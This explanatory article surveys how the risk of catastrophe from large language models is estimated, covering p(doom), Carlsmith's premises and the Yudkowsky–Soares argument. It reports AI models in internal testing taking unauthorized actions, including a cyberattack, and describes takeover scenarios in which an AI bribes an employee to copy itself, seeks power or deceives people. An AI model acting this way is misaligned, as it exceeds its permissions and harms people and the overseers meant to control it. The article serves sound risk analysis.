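# How large the danger from large language models is, and how it is estimated

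## What an estimate of the danger is an estimate of

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained first to predict text, using a vast collection of writing and computer code, and then to answer questions, reason through problems and act on instructions. The best known are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. By late 2026, they could do much more than hold a conversation. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had briefed the press in September on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, and that it had already begun training a significantly more powerful one.

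The same models now work as agents. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent receives a goal, chooses the intermediate steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, checks the results and continues, without a person approving every step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this autonomy as a matter of engineering and permissions that implies nothing about consciousness, and distinguishes how much freedom people give a system from how reliably the system uses it. An agent's errors have direct effects. According to Nolan, models in internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took actions in the outside world that their developers had not authorized, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

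### The ladder of outcomes

The danger from large language models can mean anything from fraud to extinction. The least severe kind is societal harm, which is damage to livelihoods, institutions, security or shared knowledge. In a small example from *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), scammers used fabricated video of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Next in severity is a major accident or attack, which kills many people or cripples essential services but leaves most of the world intact. A global catastrophe kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, or over 800 million at today's population. For comparison, the Black Death may have killed a third of Europe, roughly a tenth of the world's people at the time.

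The most severe outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki add irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilization. It belongs in the same category because the survivors would have lost control over humanity's long-term future.

The rungs rank outcomes by severity, and the outcomes need not happen in that order. Evidence that AI could cause one outcome does not show that it could cause the next. People live all over the world and vary widely in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone. Humanity could also reach the top rung without any disaster. People might hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons,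 until they had no realistic way to take those decisions back.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the probability of an existential outcome as a sum of two terms. The first is the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe multiplied by the probability that humanity then fails to avoid an existential outcome. The second is the probability of an existential outcome that arrives without any such catastrophe. As an example with invented numbers, if the catastrophe has a probability of 10%, one in ten such catastrophes ends existentially, and gradual loss of control adds 2%, the total is 1% plus 2%, or 3%. Two people with the same view of the future may therefore report 10% and 3%, because one is estimating the probability of a catastrophe and the other the probability of an existential outcome.

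### Four things to state

An estimate of the danger is usable once whoever made it has stated the outcome, the deadline, the systems it covers and the conditions it assumes. Published figures often lack at least one of these.

The part of an estimate most often left unclear is the outcome. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that well-known writing on the subject appears to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That is broader than extinction and covers both failures of the model itself and harm by people, organizations and states, yet the figure often appears in lists of extinction estimates. The wording of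 a question also affects the answers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question named loss of control over AI as the cause. The second cannot be more likely than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

An estimate without a deadline is similarly hard to interpret, since the probability that something happens can only grow as the period lengthens. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) distinguishes the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years from the chance that it does so within 80 to 200, and notes that at least one prominent podcaster apparently means the chance that it ever happens.

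An estimate of the danger also depends on which systems it covers. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% but calls the risk from present models low. He is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The blunders of today's chatbots therefore don't contradict his estimate, though a critic who points to them may well disagree with him about how today's systems will develop.

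Conditions are the easiest of the four to lose in retelling. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes the whole sentence. Without the "if", it becomes a prediction that Christiano did not make. One reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed splitting the number in two: the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, arrives at all, and the probability of doom given that it does. If the danger comes only through AGI, the overall figure is the product:

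P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI)

Two people can both estimate a 10% chance of doom from AGI while holding different views. One might think AGI is likely to arrive (80%) and will probably turn out well, with a 12.5% chance of doom if it does arrive. Another might doubt that AGI is coming (20%) but think doom is as likely as not if it does (50%). They would want different research and laws, and any new fact about how fast AI is improving would change their estimates by different amounts.

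### Probability, severity and expected harm

The expected harm from an outcome is its probability, a number between 0 and 1, multiplied by its severity, which is how bad it would be. A 1% chance of an event that kills 800 million people has an expected toll of 8 million deaths. A 0.1% chance of extinction has the same expected toll, given a world population of about 8 billion, and so does a harm that is certain to kill 8 million. This is why a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still rank it above harms that are already under way. It also explains why a one-in-ten risk sounds unacceptable outside the AI companies. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept that risk from an aeroplane or a drug.

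The product of probability and severity is only as good as the measure of severity. The number of deaths is a poor measure for the worst outcomes, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future while remaining numerous and prosperous, and that outcome would score zero. Extinction is also hard to score, because it would prevent future generations from being born, and people disagree deeply about how much those lives should count. If they count in full, even a tiny probability of extinction can outweigh every other concern. The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that many people dismissed arguments of that form as a kind of "mathematical blackmail". But if the estimated probability is several per cent, the expected harm is enormous even when only the deaths of people now alive are counted.

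### The term p(doom)

Most public estimates are called p(doom), for "probability of doom". The term probably first appeared in 2009, in a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in reasoning and AI. Tyler meant the probability that the world would end from any cause, and wondered why people had overestimated it so consistently. AI researchers adopted the term as shorthand, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risks. In September 2026, a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher introduced the term to people who had never heard of it. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios.

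The term did little harm as shorthand among people who had already agreed on a definition, but in wider use people leave all four particulars unstated. Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A comment under King's essay gives an example of the resulting confusion. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90%, thinking of disempowerment, and Bob says that his is 5%, thinking of extinction. Both consider disempowerment very likely and neither expects AI to kill everybody, but Alice comes away believing that Bob sees little danger. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is over whether disempowerment is worth accepting. A comment on *Taboo P(doom)* points out that the phrase could also mean either the chance that a bad outcome will happen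 or the chance that it is already inevitable.

One person can also give two estimates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Hinton at 50%, while Scribner lists him at 10% to 20%. The higher figure is his own impression of the arguments, and the lower is his estimate after allowing for the opinions of others. Hinton has given figures of both kinds, so neither source misquotes him. But a list that prints one of them beside another person's figure may be comparing a first impression with a considered judgement.

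### Converting to a yearly rate

Deadlines at least are open to arithmetic. If the danger were the same every year, a probability P over n years would correspond to a yearly rate r:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10% risk within a decade corresponds to a constant annual risk, r, of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. For a 10% risk by 2100, counting 74 years from 2026, r is 1 − 0.9^(1/74), or about 0.14%. So two people who both say "10%" can differ about sevenfold on the annual risk if they have different periods in mind.

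The gap widens if they also mean different outcomes. Suppose the person with the later deadline means the death of a tenth of humanity, and believes one in ten such catastrophes would lead to extinction. Their implied probability of extinction by 2100 is then 1%, or about 0.014% a year, which is less than a seventieth of the other person's yearly rate.

| Statement | Chance per year | Over ten years | By 2100 |
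|---|---|---|---|
| "10% within a decade", extinction | 1.05% | 10% | 54% |
| "10% by 2100", extinction | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |
| "10% by 2100", death of a tenth of humanity, one case in ten leading to extinction (extinction only) | 0.014% | 0.14% | 1% |

The constant rate is useful for comparing estimates, but hardly anyone believes in it as a forecast. People who fear superintelligence expect the danger to be low now and concentrated in the years around its arrival. Someone who placed all of the danger in the early 2030s could say both "10% within a decade" and "10% by 2100" without contradicting themselves. The conversion shows the need to ask anyone giving such estimates whether the danger continues after the first deadline and, if not, why it stops.

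Careless retelling changes these estimates. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then a few lines later changes it to "by 2030". A 10% chance over four years is about 2.6% a year, two and a half times the yearly rate implied by Hubinger's ten years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) credits the philosopher Toby Ord with a one-in-six probability of human extinction by 2100, about ten percentage points of it from AI. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the same odds, but for existential catastrophe of every kind, not only extinction, and over the next hundred years.

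### No past cases to count

An estimate can be fully stated and still not be well founded. Insurers price air travel using a century of crash records, and forecasters use physics and long records to estimate tomorrow's chance of rain. Shendruk makes both comparisons, and adds that AI has never caused an extinction and that nobody would be left to record one. There are some data on less severe harms, since a public database of AI incidents holds more than 1,600 reports, though its coverage is patchy. For extinction, a few safe years are little evidence of how large the risk is. ChatGPT has been in public use for about four years. Four safe years would be 96% likely if the yearly chance of extinction were 1.05%, and 99% likely if it were 0.14%, so observing them barely favours one rate over the other. The models of 2022 are also a poor sample of the systems that people are worried about.

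Estimates of the danger from AI are made under deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, how they would come about, or how likely they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so each figure reflects one person's assessment of how soon advanced AI will come, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Hinton gives a figure himself, but Scribner reports that he told CNN anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Some of the sceptics in *Why They Disagree* (2025) go further, holding that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism, which would rule out every figure given so far.

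People have settled into four broad positions on the same thin evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his allies hold that superhuman AI built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone. Amodei, Hinton and many researchers inside the AI companies consider catastrophe a real possibility, though less likely than not. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think AI is dangerous only in the way that other powerful technologies are. A fourth group thinks the main danger is the damage AI does to livelihoods, institutions, security and shared knowledge, whether or not it could ever cause extinction.

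## The view that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone

The fullest recent statement of the most pessimistic position is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They mean the title literally, with "it" referring to superintelligence. *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary on LessWrong, spells out two qualifications that the title omits. The thesis applies to superintelligence built under anything like present conditions and with anything close to current techniques. It is therefore a conditional forecast, and leaves open whether or when anyone will build such a system.

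The case has five premises: (1) training shapes what a model does without settling what it aims at; (2) a sufficiently capable system pursues its aims persistently; (3) almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off; (4) a much more capable system beats humanity in a conflict; and (5) nobody gets to try again after the first failure. Critics have disputed all five, and the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, answers many of their objections in a long supplement.

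### What training leaves open

Developers train a model with gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, so that its outputs score better on some measure. They do not write the model's aims into it. Because the measure applies only to outputs, many different inner workings could produce the same good outputs during training but lead to different behavior in situations that training never covered.

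Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares writes that early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. In their original environment, pursuing these things led them to have many descendants, so aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes. Humans had never been pursuing that goal in particular, but this became clear only when they gained new abilities and invented birth control.

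*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* objects that training a model for a task is less like natural selection than like breeding animals. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can select for gentleness, inspect each litter and change course, none of which evolution did. Developers, unlike breeders, can also supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want. But breeders start with a dog, whose character is already largely fixed and familiar, and they can select only for the gentleness they can see. The objection considerably weakens the analogy with evolution, but it doesn't prove that good behaviour in training comes from good aims.

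A language model also learns from an enormous amount of human writing, full of kindness and moral argument, and developers then train it further to be helpful and honest, so it might be expected to adopt some of these values. If Anyone Builds It's *If AIs are trained on human data* grants that human text makes human-like aims likelier, but argues that this doesn't help much. It compares this to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typos allowed, which improves the odds astronomically but leaves them hopeless. A model needs the concept of kindness to predict what people write, but it can use that concept without pursuing kindness.

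The blogger Scott Alexander put a better version of the objection to Yudkowsky in a written exchange, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. Children punished for stealing could learn only to avoid getting caught, and a few do, but most acquire some real aversion to theft that grows into a sense of ethics. Alexander asked why a model shouldn't do the same. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, answers that absorbing values from one's surroundings looks like a human peculiarity, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal ancestry. The supplement presents this as a guess. Because the guess is about how learning works, it is one of the few points in the argument that experiments on existing models could help to settle.

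### Whether an AI can want anything

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, is a good example of an intelligent newcomer to the argument. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main argument at the time was that an AI could not want to kill people unless it had wants, and that it was far from clear that it had any. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, makes the same argument. It fully accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

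Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they use "want" to describe a pattern of behaviour. According to *Resources for Chapter 3* from If Anyone Builds It, an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. The AI may or may not have feelings as it does this. A chess program presumably feels nothing, but it still defends its king against every attack its opponent tries.

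They expect training to produce such behaviour because it is useful. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a progression from thermostats, which respond to one quantity in one way, to wasps, which can handle a wider range of problems and seem to learn a little from experience. Training agents to finish long tasks rewards persistence, whatever the task is, because an agent that gives up at the first broken web page will not finish a month's work. Soares adds that the agent may persist towards a goal the developers did not intend.

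In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) described his earlier arguments as "layer-1", meaning objections that occur to people when they first think about the issue and that already have standard replies. He found the book better than reviews had led him to expect. Its arguments answered his reasons for dismissing the danger but did not convince him of its conclusion, and he said he was still far too uncertain to recommend any particular position.

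One version of the objection still applies under the behavioural definition. A system might be excellent at working out, on request, which actions would bring about an outcome, without pursuing that outcome or any other once it has answered. People can plan a bank robbery on paper without wanting to rob a bank. The usual reply is that the planner still wants something, if only to answer the question well. This is true, but wanting to answer a question is much less alarming than wanting to remake the world. The danger depends more on how far an AI agent's aims would reach, and how long they would last, than on whether it has any.

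### From any aim to taking over

If a superintelligence has lasting aims that are odd but not hostile, then energy, materials, computing power and staying switched on would still help with nearly all of them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates the resulting conflict with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be cubes. Everything could be red cubes, but the two people are rivals if they need the same scarce resources. Humans need farmland, water and a habitable temperature, and they could also switch the system off or build a competitor to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a passage quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), therefore expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe people out "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

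This argument is strongest for a system that always does whatever maximizes some quantity, without limit. AI Impacts calls that one well-defined concept of goal-directedness, but there are weaker ones. An agent whose only aim is to finish a report by Friday gains very little by seizing a power station. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose own step-by-step calculation gives a much lower risk, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers need not build systems with long-term aims that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. He differs most from Yudkowsky and Soares on AI of intermediate ability, which worries him less and which he hopes could help make its successors safe.

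Paul Christiano has offered a different hope, that AI may turn out at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. A system with a whole galaxy's resources could spare humanity a planet and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that only a few of the many ways an AI might care about people would be good for them. An AI might care about "free people getting what they want" and grant every wish without safeguards, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice*, a post that invited arguments from both sides, describes the dispute as unresolved.

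In several of the examples, people survive under an arrangement that they did not choose and cannot change. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't fit the book's title, because not everyone dies. The argument from a narrow target supports the claim that humanity would lose its future more strongly than it supports the claim that humanity would go extinct.

### Who would win, and whether there is a second try

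UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) points out that a single chimpanzee could beat a person to death, yet humans have driven chimpanzees close to extinction without even trying. A superintelligence would not need an army of robots at the start, since it could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. Humanity also could not rely on the threat of retaliation that helps keep peace between states. *AI Survival Stories*, in which philosophers reply to their critics, notes that deterrence requires the two sides to have roughly comparable power.

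This argument assumes that a superintelligence would face something like today's world. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, admires the book's explanation of misalignment but expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence, perhaps enough to change whether everyone dies. Defenders might have strong AI systems by then. Whether that helps depends on whether those systems are trustworthy, which in turn depends on the premise about training.

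This view assumes that failure is final, whereas in most engineering people learn from crashes. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* turns this problem into an exercise. A ball will roll down a ramp and fly off the end, and the player must say where on the floor to put a cup to catch it. The player can measure anything and try partial runs, stopping the ball at the bottom of the ramp or throwing it through the air, but gets only one full run. Developers are in a similar position if they can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and then have to rely on those methods with the first system that could.

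If ability grows gradually, developers might be able to use each generation of models to prepare for the next. Collier's main objection to the book, in *More Was Possible*, is that the idea of a single try seems to need a sudden leap in ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares no longer argue for. She also finds the book's premises incompletely explained. *Contra Collier on IABIED* answers that the danger does not depend on a sudden leap. This reply has some force, because a badly aligned system that cannot win a conflict has good reason to behave well, and it loses that reason once it can win, however slowly it got there. But gradual growth would still help, because developers would see more failures in weak systems and have longer to find the causes, and the last system too weak to win would closely resemble the first one that could. This makes a second try less necessary, provided that developers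 fix the causes of the failures they see rather than just training away the symptoms.

### Many ways to fail

Near-certainty seems strange when the conclusion depends on a chain of five uncertain premises. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or 59%. For the overall chance to reach 90%, each premise would need a chance of about 98%. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argues that the case falls short at uncertain premises like these.

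Yudkowsky and Soares think the good outcome is the one that depends on a long chain of conditions. They argue that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems, so a good future requires a superintelligence that cares about precisely that, and there are countless ways to fail to build one. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends them against the philosopher Will MacAskill. It argues that hardly anyone could be more than 90% confident that everything necessary will go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that a 10% chance of ruin is not what the book argues for. He has a point, since the reply supports alarm and a change of policy but not near-certainty of ruin.

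Extinction in a more literal sense could also happen in many ways. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify scenarios in which all or almost all humans are killed according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. They place each scenario in the first class that fits, and the killing counts as intended even if the intention was to kill only some people, as long as almost everyone dies as a result.

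| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and people starve. |
| States | Governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones. One border violation sets off automatic counterattacks, which grow into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a deadly pathogen and tries to bargain with a vaccine that only it holds, but the bargaining fails. |
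| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until it works, and then carry it out. |
| AI itself | A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into copying a more general AI for it. The two systems seize the internet, win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the surviving people as raw material. |

An AI intends the killing in only one of the five classes. Even if a model faithfully obeyed its owners, the routes through states, companies and individuals would remain open. But the five classes cover every case because Critch and Tsimerman defined them that way, and they present the scenarios as avoidable possibilities, without giving probabilities. Five routes don't by themselves make the total risk high. If each had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. Near-certainty has to come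 from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a single cause, an AI with slightly wrong aims, leads to disaster almost whatever else happens.

### Who gives figures above 80%

The few published figures at this end are vaguer than they look. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the remark, which sets no deadline and does not define doom. His estimate may well have changed again in the three years since. Press lists put Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, at 99.9% or higher. That figure dates from a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who summarized Yampolskiy's view as an almost 100% chance that AGI will eventually destroy human civilization. That wording also sets no deadline, and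 the destruction of civilization need not mean extinction.

People often credit Yudkowsky himself with even greater confidence. Hinton has said that Yudkowsky puts the probability at 99.999%, but the supplement denies this, calling it an "insane degree of confidence". Its authors also dislike giving a single probability, because someone may give a high one either because they think the world cannot prevent the catastrophe or because they think it can but won't. They fear that people who mistake the second view for the first will give up.

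Yudkowsky's record is a reason to discount his confidence. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer also points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right. A failed forecast is weak evidence about whether gradient descent produces reliable aims.

### What follows for the models that exist now

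Yudkowsky and Soares treat present models mainly as evidence about what training produces, and do not claim that any of them could kill everyone. They count strange behaviour as evidence more readily than good behaviour. They argue that a model that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, since it may behave differently once it is smarter and has far more options. But they cite strange behaviour in today's models, such as conversations that seem to keep psychotic people psychotic, as a sign that training produces a tangle of unintended drives.

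Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that works on automating labour, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers too little evidence. The charge is partly fair. It is reasonable to give a failed test somewhat more weight than a passed one, because both sides expect good behaviour from a commercial product. If a well-aligned model would pass a given test 95% of the time and a subtly misaligned one 90% of the time, a pass favours good alignment by a ratio of only 1.06, while a failure favours misalignment by 2 to 1. But fifty independent passes would favour good alignment by about 15 to 1. To keep discounting them, Yudkowsky and Soares have to hold that the tests are not really independent, or that a superintelligence would differ so much from earlier models that their good behaviour is hardly evidence about its own.

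## The view that catastrophe is a real but minority possibility

Many prominent AI researchers accept much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but still expect humanity to survive. Most of their estimates of the risk lie between 5% and 50%. They agree that a misaligned superintelligence could be fatal, but they see a good chance that developers will solve alignment, or that people will notice failures and correct them in time. They worry about later models, which some of them expect very soon, and none of them thinks the models now on sale could end the world.

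### The September 2026 statements

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

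Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in a reply to Coxon, saying that Coxon was right. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% did not seem unreasonable and that 1% would be silly, though nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, mistakenly credits Hubinger's figure to Coxon. It also reports that Hinton once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

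The next day Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If only a superintelligence could take over, the two full-speed figures imply a more than 30% chance that one, once built, would do so within the year. One of his reasons is that the companies' security is so weak that somebody might well steal a dangerous model they held back.

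These statements are not independent, because Hubinger was answering Coxon and Hinton spoke during the same news story. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is better evidence than his percentage, because he leads that work and knows how it is going.

### What each figure refers to

| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | The coming decades |
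| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization, misuse included | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | One year |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete |
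| Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |

Several of these people give figures close to 10%, but they don't agree. Converted to a constant yearly rate, Christiano's latest figure is about ten times Hubinger's and about a hundred times Carlsmith's, and the three figures are for different outcomes. Christiano's older figures, which *If Anyone Builds It* collects with Bengio's, cover a period that begins only when powerful AI exists. One of them, 46%, is not far from what his November figures imply, so he may have changed his mind mainly about how soon such AI will come.

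Amodei gave his range in a podcast interview three years ago, though Scribner repeats it without a date. The range includes misuse, so he could keep it unchanged even if he became confident that Anthropic's models would never act against people on their own.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) dates Hinton's higher figure, more than 50%, to April 2024, and also quotes him as saying that he would tell governments 10% within 20 years. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answered that he wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, and that he was not making a forecast. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

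Huang is right that Hinton's number isn't based on a study, and Hinton, who has called such figures a "gut feeling", hardly disputes this. But Hinton does have an argument, which Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He thinks that a system pursuing whatever goal people give it may derive subgoals, and that one of these could be to get rid of people. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's third premise. The number shows only that Hinton finds the argument plausible but isn't convinced by it.

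### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most careful estimate of this kind and shows all its steps. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI safety. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people.

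Carlsmith then breaks the route to catastrophe into six premises. He gives each one a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply the probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
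| High-impact failure: some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He is unsure how strong the incentives to build systems that plan for themselves will be, because collections of specialized tools that don't plan might perform most of the tasks. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because training rewards measured behaviour and doesn't directly control the system's objectives. But a developer only needs a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet, and strong selection against visible power-seeking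 might achieve that. He also expects warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people, before any trillion-dollar disaster. A disaster of that size would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, but it would still be far less severe than the end of human control.

A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed very high. Of those 95 points, about 48 are the chance that nobody can build these systems by 2070, or that nobody has a strong reason to. Another 31 are the chance that alignment is not so hard, and only about 15 depend on people preventing or containing failures. The estimate therefore relies heavily on the technology not arriving. For somebody who thinks today's agents already show that such systems are feasible and that people have strong reasons to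 build them, Carlsmith's remaining numbers multiply to 9.9%.

Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10% in May 2022. He gave no reason in the note he added to the report. Expecting advanced AI sooner could alone explain most of the increase, without any change in his view of alignment. Since then he has written more about solutions than about probabilities. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he explains how he thinks developers could solve the technical part of the problem.

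### What his reviewers made of the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021, updated until 2023) includes answers from twelve of them, whose overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who assigned his probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, and then about 4% on reflection.

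Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate short-range forecasts. The table compares their combined answers with Carlsmith's and with those of two reviewers at opposite ends of the range: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and David Thorstad, a philosopher.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
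|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought the systems were more likely to arrive and harder to align. Their estimates imply about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI, not far below his 13.5%. Unlike him, they thought people would almost certainly contain such a disaster.

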